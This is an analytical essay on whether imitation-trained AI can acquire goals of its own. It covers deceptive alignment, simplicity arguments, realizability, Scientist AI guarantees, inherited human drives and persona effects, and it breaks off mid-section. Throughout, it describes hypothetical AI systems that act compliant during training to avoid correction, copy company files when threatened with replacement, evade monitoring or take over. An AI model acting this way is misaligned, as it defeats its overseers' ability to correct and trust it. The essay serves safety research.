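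They consider one exception. When the subroutine returns a plan, it changes the values stored in part of the computer's memory. If its available actions were writing values to those same locations, it would look for values whose presence there would itself bring about the goal, and returning the plan would carry it out. But the argument for the subroutine's existence is only that the imitator needs it to reproduce human planning. People don't plan by choosing what to write into a computer's memory, so running the subroutine with those actions would not help predict them.

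This is a strong reply to the idea that a planner could break out of an imitator. But the office system sends its predictions as emails even without a breakout, so much depends on which goal the planner receives.

In another forum discussion, one participant worried that a system might be very good at planning towards objectives but only mediocre at working out which objective a person has. It would predict the person's plans well in training but later occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong objective. For example, the worker might spend two years sending a client everything he asks for within a day. That record fits both a wish to keep his business and a wish for him to have whatever he asks for. Then he asks for access to the company's files. If she wants to keep his business but the system infers the other aim, its planner will open the files, and if one method fails, it may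 try another. This can happen without any part of the system breaking out, and even if the system plans no better than she does.

Whether this is a novel goal depends on how consistent the mistake is. If the system guesses her aim afresh for every email, it will make scattered mistakes, though it will plan each one well. If it settles on the same wrong aim for a whole class of situations, its behaviour will steer towards an outcome she would not seek, which meets the definition of a novel goal. The participant who raised the worry thought a very accurate predictor would be safe and a somewhat accurate one might not be. That seems right as long as "accurate" means accurate in the situations the system will meet in use as well as those in the record.

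### From containing a planner to having a new goal

Both sides largely accept that a good imitator of people would contain something that plans, though experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do. A defender of imitation told Krueger that imitating humans is meant to produce a weak, cautious and lazy planner, and that something would have gone very wrong if no planner emerged.

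They disagree about whether the planner would have the wrong aims. Krueger argues that the copy will be inexact, which is surely true, but a planner can be inexact without having a different goal. For example, it might search less thoroughly than the worker or have false beliefs about hotel prices. Such faults cause ordinary mistakes, however many there are, and only an error in the objective would produce a new goal.

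The simplicity argument gives a reason to expect some errors of that kind, because an objective without limits or exceptions is shorter to state, but it applies only where the record doesn't show the limits. The attention-director argument gives a reason to expect a part that aims at accurate prediction, but it assumes that this part would seek control of the outside world to make its predictions accurate. The rational subroutine argument assumes that a planner that helps predict someone else's actions has its own goals and a way to pursue them. None of the three arguments shows that a wrong objective would persist from one email to the next, which is necessary for the system to try another route when the first one fails.

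## The view that a model with other goals could imitate during training

An imitator could match the worker on every recorded decision and still have a goal she lacks. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that has worked out that training changes models that perform badly, so it performs well until training ends and then pursues its own goal. They call this deceptive alignment. If the office system contained a planner that aimed to get the company's files to an outside account, and it acted on that goal during training, it would predict that the worker opens the files. Training would correct this prediction because it doesn't match the record. A deceptively aligned planner would avoid the correction by predicting what the worker actually did.

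### An argument about reinforcement learning

Their example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for getting to corner A quickly, but it contains a planner whose objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in either of those, training replaces its objective with reaching A.

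An agent that heads for B in the first episode gets there once and then goes to A in the other four. An agent that goes to A in the first two episodes keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. If the planner knows all this and counts visits to B over all five episodes, its best strategy is to go to A during training and to B afterwards.

Hubinger and colleagues think that deceptive alignment requires three things:

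- The planner's objective covers what happens after training has changed the model.
- The planner can tell that training favours a certain kind of behaviour and has some idea what kind.
- The planner expects this pressure to end eventually.

The grid example assumes a planner that cares about more than the current episode, knows about training, and expects training to end. If any of these conditions were missing, the planner would see no reason to wait before going to B. Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative and don't claim to know how often real systems would meet all three. They think an objective that extends across training updates is most plausible when the task itself requires one, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones.

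The grid agent learns from reward, so the example concerns reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's other material on deceptive alignment also concerns reinforcement learning, and that examples about one kind of algorithm don't establish a claim about another. They add that Hubinger and many others still believe the argument covers imitators, so Cohen and Hutter write out an imitation version before answering it.

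Their version compares two networks that fit the record equally well. One simulates what the worker might do and outputs the resulting probabilities. The other contains a planner with its own goal. The planner believes that its program runs on a computer on Earth, that training pushes its outputs towards the worker's recorded actions, and that its outputs will affect the world once the company starts using the system. It therefore imitates her during training to keep the network's weights from changing. Even in this version, they claim only that training might produce the network with the planner, not that it probably would.

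The grid agent gives up visits to B while it waits, but a planner that imitates recordings gives up nothing, because nobody sends the emails it predicts during training. If it predicted that the worker would open the files, it would incur a penalty and the files would stay closed. However, it has also never seen its outputs affect anything outside the computer.

### Which goal takes longer to describe

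In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger gave a reason to expect the deceptive kind of model. He imagined two planners that search for actions in the same way and differ only in their goals. One has the goal its designers trained for, and the other has some unrelated goal. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of something, then

K(aligned planner) − K(deceptive planner) ≈ K(aligned goal) − K(deceptive goal).

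The aligned planner acts directly on its goal, so the goal has to specify everything the designers wanted, which is likely to make it long. The deceptive planner's goal can be almost anything, since nearly any goal gives it a reason to behave well during training. A training process that favours short descriptions can therefore produce a deceptive planner with a very short goal.

Suppose the aligned goal takes 300 bits to describe and a deceptive goal takes 200. If each extra bit halves a candidate's prior weight, the deceptive planner starts with about 10^30 times the weight of the aligned one. In the earlier example of a rival that planned better than the worker, 1,000 recorded decisions were enough to cancel a 60-bit advantage. No number of decisions can cancel the 100-bit advantage here, because both planners give the same probabilities to everything in the record.

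The comparison looks weaker for imitators, because their aligned goal may be short. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, objected that the objective in a training scheme she had proposed was not complicated, and the same seems true of "predict what the worker does next". Most of the length comes from knowledge of the worker's clients and habits, which the deceptive planner also needs to predict the worker equally well. An imitator may not need a goal, since it could compute the worker's likely actions and output them, as the simpler of Cohen and Hutter's two networks does. Hubinger's argument therefore applies more strongly to systems that designers train to serve a long list of human values.

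Nobody knows how to prove that a deceptive imitator must have a longer description than a plain one, and Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, calls a claim of this kind "exactly wrong" for that reason. The argument for the claim is that a deceptive imitator needs everything a plain imitator needs, plus a goal, a planner and a theory of its own training. But if the data come from people who plan, a good model already has to describe goals and planning, and a deceptive model can reuse those descriptions. If the data include text about the whole world, the model may have to describe AI training as well. Demski adds that a short piece of extra code might be enough to turn any harmless model into a treacherous one. The harmless model would still be shorter, but a treacherous model only ten bits longer would have about a thousandth of the harmless model's weight, which is too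 much for anyone who wants the chance of disaster to be below one in a million.

Speed may matter as well as length. Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive planner to need more computation, because it has to look for opportunities as well as do its task. A preference for fast models would count against such a planner, though the extra computation might be small on a hard task.

### Beliefs that prediction does not require

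Cohen and Hutter's first objection to the imitation version is that a planner inside an imitator doesn't need the beliefs the story attributes to it. Training produces and keeps such a planner only because it makes predictions more accurate. Like the attention director, it can do this with a model that covers only the calculation in progress, without believing in a world that lasts any longer. That model contains no future in which the planner could pursue a goal, so the planner has no reason to protect its parameters.

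Cohen and Hutter also question whether the planner would see itself in the way the deceptive story requires. In that story, it identifies itself with a program on a particular machine that will still exist after training. They argue that physics doesn't settle what a planner should count as itself, so the planner couldn't simply discover the answer. Existing planning programs work without any view of what they are. A deceptive network would need these additional assumptions built in, which makes it more complex than proponents of the story suggest.

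The point about identity is the weaker of the two, because Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that the planner needn't think of itself as one lasting agent. It could instead learn that successors will follow it and that its outputs affect what they are like. But it would still need a goal about what those successors do, and a belief that its present output influences them.

The point about a lasting world is strong for behavioural cloning, where an output doesn't affect which example comes next. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, reaches a similar conclusion about pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. Wheaton thinks long-term goals and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it) are very unlikely to appear at that stage. Later training could produce them, but Wheaton argues that deception would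 then depend on the order in which they appeared, and that the dangerous orders are unlikely.

Some of the necessary knowledge could come from the inputs. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that forecasts technology stocks. Its designers might give it data on current AI to improve its forecasts, and it could learn about its own situation from the same data. The office system might likewise read emails in which managers discuss how they trained it, and knowing this would help it predict what they write next. For the system to become deceptive, though, some part of it would have to treat its outputs as actions that affect the training those emails describe.

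Long-term goals could also come from the worker. She may plan a year ahead to win a client, so the part of the system that copies her planning has to handle goals that outlast any single training update. The system would normally use this ability only to predict her, and it isn't clear why training on recordings would lead it to plan about its own parameters. This changes if the company keeps training the system while it runs the mailbox. The new examples would include clients' replies to its own emails, and a model that represented how its outputs affect later inputs would predict those replies better.

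### A part that only approves the imitation

Cohen and Hutter's other objection would apply even if the planner had all the right beliefs. A deceptive network must contain a part that computes what the worker would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the planner only runs the subimitator and passes on its answer. Cohen and Hutter say that a rock could do this job, since the planner always makes the same choice. Training should therefore tend to replace the planner with a constant "yes". Or it might reuse the planner's parameters for something more useful, such as recognizing situations in which the worker makes an exception. Either way, the unwanted goal would be gone before the company started using the system.

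They don't think the planner could prevent this. After each example, training adjusts every parameter in whichever direction makes the recorded action more probable. If the planner doesn't fully approve the subimitator's answer, the prediction gets worse and training changes the network more. If the planner does fully approve it, it has no further choice to make, so it can't control the many separate adjustments to its own parameters.

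Hubinger and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Once a planner is fully deceptive, its goal does not affect its behaviour in training, so training does little to change the goal. They say the goal may "crystallize", or become fixed, apart from random drift and any pressure towards shorter or faster models.

Who is right depends on what training does to parts of the network that don't affect its output. If small changes to a parameter don't affect the output, the penalty for wrong predictions doesn't change that parameter, which favours Hubinger and colleagues. But many training procedures also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which gradually removes whatever the network doesn't use. A network with little spare capacity would also predict better if it reused its idle parameters. Nobody in this debate estimates how fast these changes would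 happen, and an unwanted goal that would eventually disappear could still be there if training stopped soon enough.

Cohen and Hutter admit that this is not "a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the design of the network. They are much more confident in arguments that hold for every design. If a network feeds results back into itself or uses the same parameters in several places, the planner and the subimitator may overlap. The objection then applies only to parameters that belong to the planner and not to the subimitator. This exception is important because language models use the same parameters at every position in a text.

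They offer an analogy for a planner that lies entirely within the subimitator. Suppose a network learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings, and is then trained only on pictures. Its ability to name artists will fade as its parameters specialize in pictures. Similarly, they expect that parameters that both imitate the worker and decide whether to imitate her will stop making that decision, because a constant "yes" could replace it.

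The analogy works best when the two tasks need different skills. But a deceptive planner might use the same reasoning to predict how the worker would win over a client and to pursue a goal of its own. Training would then preserve that reasoning, leaving only the goal and the rule for when to act on it unused. These might take up very little of the network, and it is hard to say how quickly they would fade.

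Demski would not be satisfied even if both objections succeeded. He regards the stories in Hubinger and colleagues' paper as illustrations, and thinks people who refute them miss the main problem. A large enough family of models includes some that have harmful goals and fit the training data very well. A powerful search for models that fit the data may find one, and no one has an argument that rules this out. Demski says this applies equally to networks trained only to predict and those trained on reward. Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe, whereas Demski puts it on anyone who claims a system is safe. They could all be right about the facts, since a catastrophe may be unlikely even if nobody can show that it is.

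### Random and conditional departures

Designers can deal with random departures from imitation by running enough tests. If the office system opened the files at random in some fraction of its runs, 3,000 trial runs in which it never did so would make us about 95% confident that the fraction was below one in 1,000. This holds only if the trials resemble later runs.

A conditional departure happens only in certain circumstances, such as when someone plans to replace the system. If no such plan comes up in the tests, more clean runs give us no more evidence about this danger. In his discussion with Kosoy, Hubinger accepted that designers might be able to work around random departures, but he thought the same approach would fail against conditional ones.

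Ordinary mistakes can also appear only in some situations. The system might mishandle its first booking in a foreign currency because the worker never made one. Designers can look for such gaps by testing a wider range of situations. Deceptive alignment is harder to test for because the planner changes its behavior when training and testing no longer threaten its goal. A wider range of tests won't reveal that change unless the planner mistakes a test for real use.

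Demski also notes that rare errors can be catastrophic if something selects when they occur, even if the same number of errors at random times would do little harm. He suggests that a formal guarantee might have to give more weight to accuracy on important decisions.

### Whether a model can tell that training has ended

Kosoy's proposal in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was meant to remove the difference between training and use. Designers would train a predictor without real-world data, in a great many computer-generated environments drawn from a prior that favours simple ones. The predictor would earn a small reward for accurate predictions, earn nothing for asking a human, and lose points for giving any outcome much too high a probability.

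For each prediction, the reward would be 1 − (1 − δ) × r, where r is the largest value of (p + ε) / (q + ε) across all outcomes, p is the predicted probability of an outcome, and q is its true probability. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while being certain of an outcome that never happens earns about −900, so an unsure predictor does better to ask. Kosoy said that this formula was probably not quite right but that something similar might work.

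Kosoy's argument depends on realizability, here meaning that the real world is like another environment drawn from the same prior as the training environments. If so, the model cannot distinguish training from use, and so cannot confine its bad behaviour to use. Any tendency to depart from good predictions would show up in training about as often as in use. She estimated that testing a model in n environments, each for as long as it would later run, could reduce the probability of failure to the order of 1/n.

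A model that can't tell training from use might still pursue its own goal some of the time. Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of the grid example in which the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. They calculate that its best policy is to go to B with a probability of about 0.61 in each episode. It then reaches B about 1.13 times on average, compared with once if it always goes there. But it also has an 85% chance of going to B during the two training episodes, in which case training changes its objective. Hiding the difference between training and use thus makes the model depart from the intended behavior at random instead of only in use, so testing can usually catch it.

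Hubinger replied that machine learning never looks like this in practice. He thought a competitive system would need access to internet text, if not the ability to act in the world, and that it would learn from dates and news in the text what stage it had reached. He said Kosoy's objection to his complexity comparison was fair, since the comparison assumed that training and use differ. But he thought it was probably impossible to keep any competitive model from telling them apart.

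Kosoy answered that the absence of existing systems like hers was weak evidence against them. She also gave a reason to think they could compete. A model that makes a false prediction on purpose must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false. A training method powerful enough to produce such a model, she argued, should also be able to produce one that uses this knowledge to abstain. Abstaining when several explanations fit the data is a general skill, so a model could learn it from artificial environments.

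Hubinger doubted this. He thought training might easily find a planner that had a short goal and worked out everything else while running, but have much more trouble finding a reliably careful predictor. He also expected that designers would have to train the system further on real data, which would outweigh the effect of the artificial environments.

Kosoy and Hubinger eventually agreed that much of their disagreement was about realizability. Kosoy thought Hubinger's intuition came from believing that the realizability assumption was false. Hubinger accepted that realizability was the difficulty under Kosoy's definition, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption applied in practice.

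The office system doesn't meet Kosoy's condition. Its training data come from two particular years, and every email it handles afterwards has a later date. Removing the dates wouldn't be enough, because the emails also mention new products and events. With behavioural cloning, the system's own actions also create situations that differ from those in the training data. DAgger reduces that difference, but the emails would still be newer than the training data. Recognizing a new date wouldn't by itself make the system deceptive. It would also need a goal of its own that had lasted through training.

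## The view that the demonstrators' own goals are the danger

Suppose the office worker hears that her company plans to replace her, and she copies its client list to a private account before she leaves. Later, the system reads an email about replacing it with a newer product and copies the client list to an outside account. It has arguably imitated her perfectly. Its goal isn't new, its error rate is zero, and asking her what to do wouldn't help if she answered honestly.

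Bengio and colleagues think this kind of inheritance could be dangerous, partly because nobody chooses or controls which drives a system picks up from human text. They expect the problem to get worse when later training rewards outputs for their effect on human raters.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitated drives could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't seem to help with a user's task. Their example is peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. A system that pursued only its task would have little reason to take that risk, whereas people often protect their colleagues. But today's leading models have also learned from reward, and neither paper separates the effects of reward from those of imitation.

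### Whether Cohen's two papers agree

Michael Cohen's defence of imitation and his paper with Bengio are mostly compatible because they concern different outcomes. Cohen and Hutter address only extinction. The harms Bengio and colleagues describe include much smaller ones, such as a system copying itself to an outside server, persuading its operators to switch off monitoring, or helping one person accumulate too much money or computing power. People often evade supervision and accumulate power, so a faithful copy of a person might too, even if it is unlikely to cause extinction.

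Bengio and colleagues cite Cohen and Hutter only in connection with deceptive alignment and don't discuss how the two positions fit together. The two positions still differ in emphasis. Cohen and Hutter want lighter rules for imitators, while Bengio and colleagues treat imitation as one source of goals that designers never specified and propose a way to avoid it.

### Predicting people without copying them

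Their proposal, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true instead of choosing what to write next. Two features of the design are meant to keep it from acquiring goals, and a third is meant to block harmful answers.

Every record in the training data is labeled as either a fact or something that someone said. Only direct measurements, the results of programs that someone has run, and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. For example, one record would be that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s².

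Suppose the office worker writes, "This office would collapse without me." An ordinary imitator learns to write such things itself, whereas the Predictor learns only that she wrote it and has to explain why. The training procedure must include the possible explanation that her claim is true. Another might be that she wants to keep her job. Someone can then ask the Predictor whether the office would collapse without her, rather than whether she would say so.

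Bengio and colleagues set out what this labelling must achieve but don't provide a program that does it. They also claim that a good Predictor would still be able to predict the next word of a text. If so, a company could ask it what the worker would write next, send the answer as an email, and have an imitator again. They acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop people from using the Predictor as part of a system that pursues goals.

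The second feature is called consequence-invariant training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the designers never reward it or choose between saved versions of it based on what happened after people used its answers. It may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. If the designers later observe those effects, they can add them to the data for a new training run.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and people can see the Predictor's forecast of its next move. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. If the Predictor gives a 70% chance of a move to the right, the marker moves right with a probability of 70%. A Predictor that wanted the marker to reach 5 could forecast a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was to the left of 5, and a 25% chance whenever it was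 to the right. Its forecasts would be accurate, so their accuracy would not reveal the preference.

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to define having no such preference. In this example, left and right are mirror images around zero, so the forecast at zero must be 50%, and any pull towards 5 on one side requires an equal pull towards −5 on the other. This rules out steering to 5 from everywhere, but they point out that it allows steering to zero. They prove that the ideal Predictor, which has exactly the beliefs that the data and the prior justify, meets the symmetry condition. A real Predictor may not, because they require only the training process to be symmetric.

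The last feature is a guardrail against a harm that the designers specify. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of that harm compared with giving no answer. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

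With a threshold of 0.1, each answer can multiply the odds of harm by about 1.105. If 100 such increases compounded, they would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total increase over the whole period of use. Someone has to check or assume that even the ideal Predictor would stay within that limit.

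### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are too low in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than the overall limit. Their Theorem 5.26 says that at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

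To define R, they sort possible Predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones overall. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. The proof is short because if the dangerous share after training is at most C × R in every band, it is also at most C × R overall. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

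The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together, and few Predictors would make all of them. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. The argument for a small C is that training does not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers, so it could favour the dangerous Predictors only by accident.

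Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the resulting number is tiny almost entirely because the illustration treats errors as independent. A network uses the same weights in every conversation, so one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 consistently failed to recognize slow manipulation, and this was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least about 1%. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if many Predictors in a band share the relevant kind of error. They also say that R and C can't be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would show that R is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

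Demski's concern about deceptive models applies here too. If a short piece of extra code can make a harmless model treacherous, a model can be treacherous without having 10,000 separate faults.

Readers who doubt the assumption about C can use a simpler result. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal Predictor, so if the ideal Predictor is safe behind the guardrail, the trained one eventually will be too. This result doesn't cover the Predictors that training produces along the way, which is why Bengio and colleagues wanted the theorem.

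### What they exclude and the objections they answer

The safety argument covers only harm caused by goals that arise within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, if they don't form a coordinated pattern;
- people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm;
- hazards that the ideal Predictor would miss because the data contain too little about them;
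- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to steer the answers;
- queries designed to trick the system;
- goal-pursuing systems built around the Predictor;
- several Predictors that interact with one another.

They also leave open how designers should decide what counts as harm.

One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, so a capable Predictor might try to make the world easier to predict. They reply that training never rewards this, because the data are fixed before the Predictor's answers have any effect. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which would make a long-term scheme harder to carry out. This reply seems right for a single training run. But it might be hard to keep the Predictor's effects from influencing selection over many runs, because companies usually judge a product by what happens when customers use it. A company that kept whichever Predictor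 led to the best sales would be selecting for consequences again.

Another objection is that training might produce a dangerous Predictor by chance, perhaps one that contains a planner. They reply that coordinated errors are rare, whether the errors come from a planner or from ordinary inaccuracy.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a published price forecast moves the market. The Predictor therefore estimates what would happen if the system released each possible forecast. If several forecasts would each come true if released, a separate program, rather than the Predictor, chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

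A harder objection to answer is that the Predictor might have learned something that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues require it to reason through explicit statements in plain language, each with a probability, so that people can inspect the reasoning and training can penalize contradictions. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network has learned may not be expressible in words.

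The remaining objection is that nobody can compute the ideal beliefs exactly. The reply is that approximation errors are a reason for caution and for withholding more answers, but they don't give the Predictor a reason to steer the world.

### When the demonstrators are millions of authors

The worry about inherited goals is easier to assess with one demonstrator, because people can find out what she is like. But a language model learns from millions of authors. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes such a model as a mixture of implicit authors. Given some text, the model acts as if it first picks an author who might have written it, then continues it as that author would.

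Suppose a company trains the office system on the records of thousands of workers, 1% of whom would take company files if someone planned to replace them. A perfect imitator of this group acts as if it picked a worker at random at the start of each run. In about one run in 100, it would imitate a worker who takes files, and it would keep doing so throughout the run, trying another route if the first one failed. If the mailbox already contained an email that such workers were 20 times as likely to write as other workers, the chance would rise from 1% to about 17%.

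These runs would not count as errors, since the imitator would match the group exactly. The company can't use a bound on the imitator's distance from the group to find out whether the group includes people it would not want to copy. It could choose its demonstrators more carefully, or include a long life story in the model's input, which *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* mentions as a way to keep a model imitating roughly one person.

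Chatbots add a further difficulty because most of the people who wrote their training text were not writing as an AI assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual assistant as "the nearest available interpolation of voices" in that text, held only lightly in place by later training. Such a blend might have one author's aims and another's skills, a combination that no single demonstrator had.

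Many of the voices also belong to invented characters. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills one of the two astronauts who plan to disconnect it. HAL's writers didn't want to kill anyone. A model that continues the script in HAL's voice imitates those writers accurately and produces only text. But if someone connects the model to a real spacecraft, the same accurate imitation could lead it to pursue a goal that none of its human demonstrators had. Whether that goal counts as new depends on whether the demonstrator is the writer or the character.

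### A story about a dangerous AI

In 2022, Gwern Branwen published *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, a story about an AI that takes over the world. In the argument Cohen and Hutter reconstruct from it, an imitator of human text comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as it expects such stories to go, by taking control of humanity and causing its extinction. According to Cohen and Hutter, Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

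They doubt the first step because the imitator's data come from humans on Earth, which explains the text better than a story about a superintelligence does. But someone could start such a story on purpose, as the makers of the program ChaosGPT did.

Their main reply is that a human author could not write a working plan for taking over the world. A novelist can describe a character taking over a fictional world, but only vaguely at the difficult points, because the novelist doesn't know how to take over the real one. If you wrote such a story in a document connected to the internet, your character would not take over anything, and neither would a character written by an imitator of you.

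This is a good reply to the claim about extinction. It is less reassuring about smaller harms, because plenty of authors know how to copy a client list to an outside account. A model trained on all kinds of text might also combine a motive from a novel with a method from a technical manual. The reply to the first step is weaker for a chatbot, because its instructions usually say, truthfully, that it is an AI. This makes text about how AIs behave, including fiction, relevant to predicting what it should say next.

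### Changing what the training text says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of that text to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

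The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

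| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may be weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The rise also disappeared on the questions without matching documents. There is much stronger evidence that descriptions of good behaviour help, because that effect was large and carried over to new situations. Removing discussion of AI also helped, although the filter removed favourable descriptions as well as unfavourable ones.

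All four models then went through the same chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which is a serious complication for the view that stories about dangerous AI produce dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Adding the documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of the basic training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

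The models were small, and the researchers trained only one of each kind because of the cost. The further training didn't include the reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. A choice between two written options doesn't show whether a model would pursue an outcome over many steps. The extra documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Still, the experiment shows that descriptions of AI can change what a model predicts an AI would do, even though the people who wrote the original text weren't demonstrating their own behaviour.

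A model's good answers might not reveal which character it has adopted. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that a model about to be trained as an assistant could infer that its role is a well-behaved AI, or one that only pretends to be well-behaved. Both characters would behave identically during that training, so it could not correct a wrong guess. The pretending character resembles deceptive alignment, but the model could adopt it by copying a familiar character, without first having a goal of its own. The paper notes that real examples of chatbots overwhelmingly show good behaviour, and predicts that these examples will matter most if AI develops gradually. Text about superintelligence portrays AI far less favourably.

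### Models that act out characters

Human characters in training stories can also influence an assistant. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. In ordinary conversation after training, the assistant showed a quirk that belonged to the helpful characters. The researchers call this an affinity effect, in which an assistant picks up traits from characters it resembles.

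In one experiment, the stories revealed the characters' preferences only through body language and manner. After training, the assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered a choice. None of the stories contained such a choice, so the model had inferred a dislike and acted on it in a new way. Another experiment used stories to give the assistant bad behaviours that appeared only after a particular trigger. Ordinary tests tend to miss behaviours of this kind.

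A model playing a character may not go as far as the character would. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and had language models play the characters from a chosen point in the story. At each decision, they compared the character's action with the same model's action without the character. In three-quarters of the decisions, the model's usual behaviour was already something the character would accept. When the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. That caution may come from the models' later training, in which case a pure imitator of text might play a villain with less restraint.

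## What a small error rules out and what it only makes rare

If an imitator gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does, after every possible history, its behaviour can't show a goal the demonstrator lacks. The probability of any course of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the actions have the same probabilities and the environment responds the same way, every outcome is equally likely whether the imitator or the demonstrator is acting. The imitator might still contain a planner with its own goal, but only if that goal never changed what the imitator did.

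A small error on the training distribution is a much weaker guarantee. It limits how often the imitator does things the demonstrator wouldn't, and only under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded.

### From a distance to a probability

Suppose the company has 10,000 recorded episodes, far more than one worker could produce, and chooses among a million candidate policies, far fewer than a real network can represent. By the log-loss bound, the squared Hellinger distance is then at most 2 × ln(1,000,000/0.01)/10,000, or about 0.0037, with 99% confidence.

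This limits the probability of any event. Sort all possible episodes into those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. Sorting can only hide differences between the worker's episodes and the imitator's, so the distance can't grow. If the event has probability p under the imitator and q under the worker, then

|√p − √q| ≤ Hellinger distance.

The Hellinger distance is the square root of 0.0037, or about 0.061. Foster and colleagues don't halve the squared distance, so anyone who starts from a halved figure has to double it first. The table gives the resulting limits:

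| Worker's probability per episode | Imitator's probability is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 14.2% |

The imitator must cause common events about as often as the worker does, but the limit on how often it causes rare ones hardly depends on her behavior. If she would never open the company's files to an outsider, the imitator can still do so in up to 37 episodes out of 10,000.

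The 0.37% bound limits how often the circumstances arise and the system also acts on them in the same episode. If plans to replace the system come up in 5% of episodes, it can open the files in at most about 7% of those. If they come up in one episode in 1,000, it can open the files every time without exceeding the bound. If they never came up while the company was recording, the bound doesn't limit what the system does when they come up later.

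More data lowers the limit slowly. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 37 million recorded episodes, or nearly 1.5 million years of the worker's time. A better proof would lower the limit somewhat, but only so far, because a record can miss rare events. If replacement plans come up in one episode in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a record of 10,000 episodes contains none. The learner then can't use the record to tell the worker from a candidate that leaks whenever it can. Foster and colleagues prove that even with only two candidate policies, no learner can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of episodes.

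A small error after every possible history would be much better than a small average error. Suppose the imitator's probability for any set of actions is always within one in a million of the worker's. Over 1,000 decisions, its chance of doing something she would never do is at most 0.1%, whatever circumstances arise. It could still favour an outcome of its own, but so weakly that it would hardly ever bring it about.

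### Which way the divergence runs

Behavioural cloning reduces the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator. This divergence weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. An action she never takes has zero weight, so giving it probability increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for the actions she does take.

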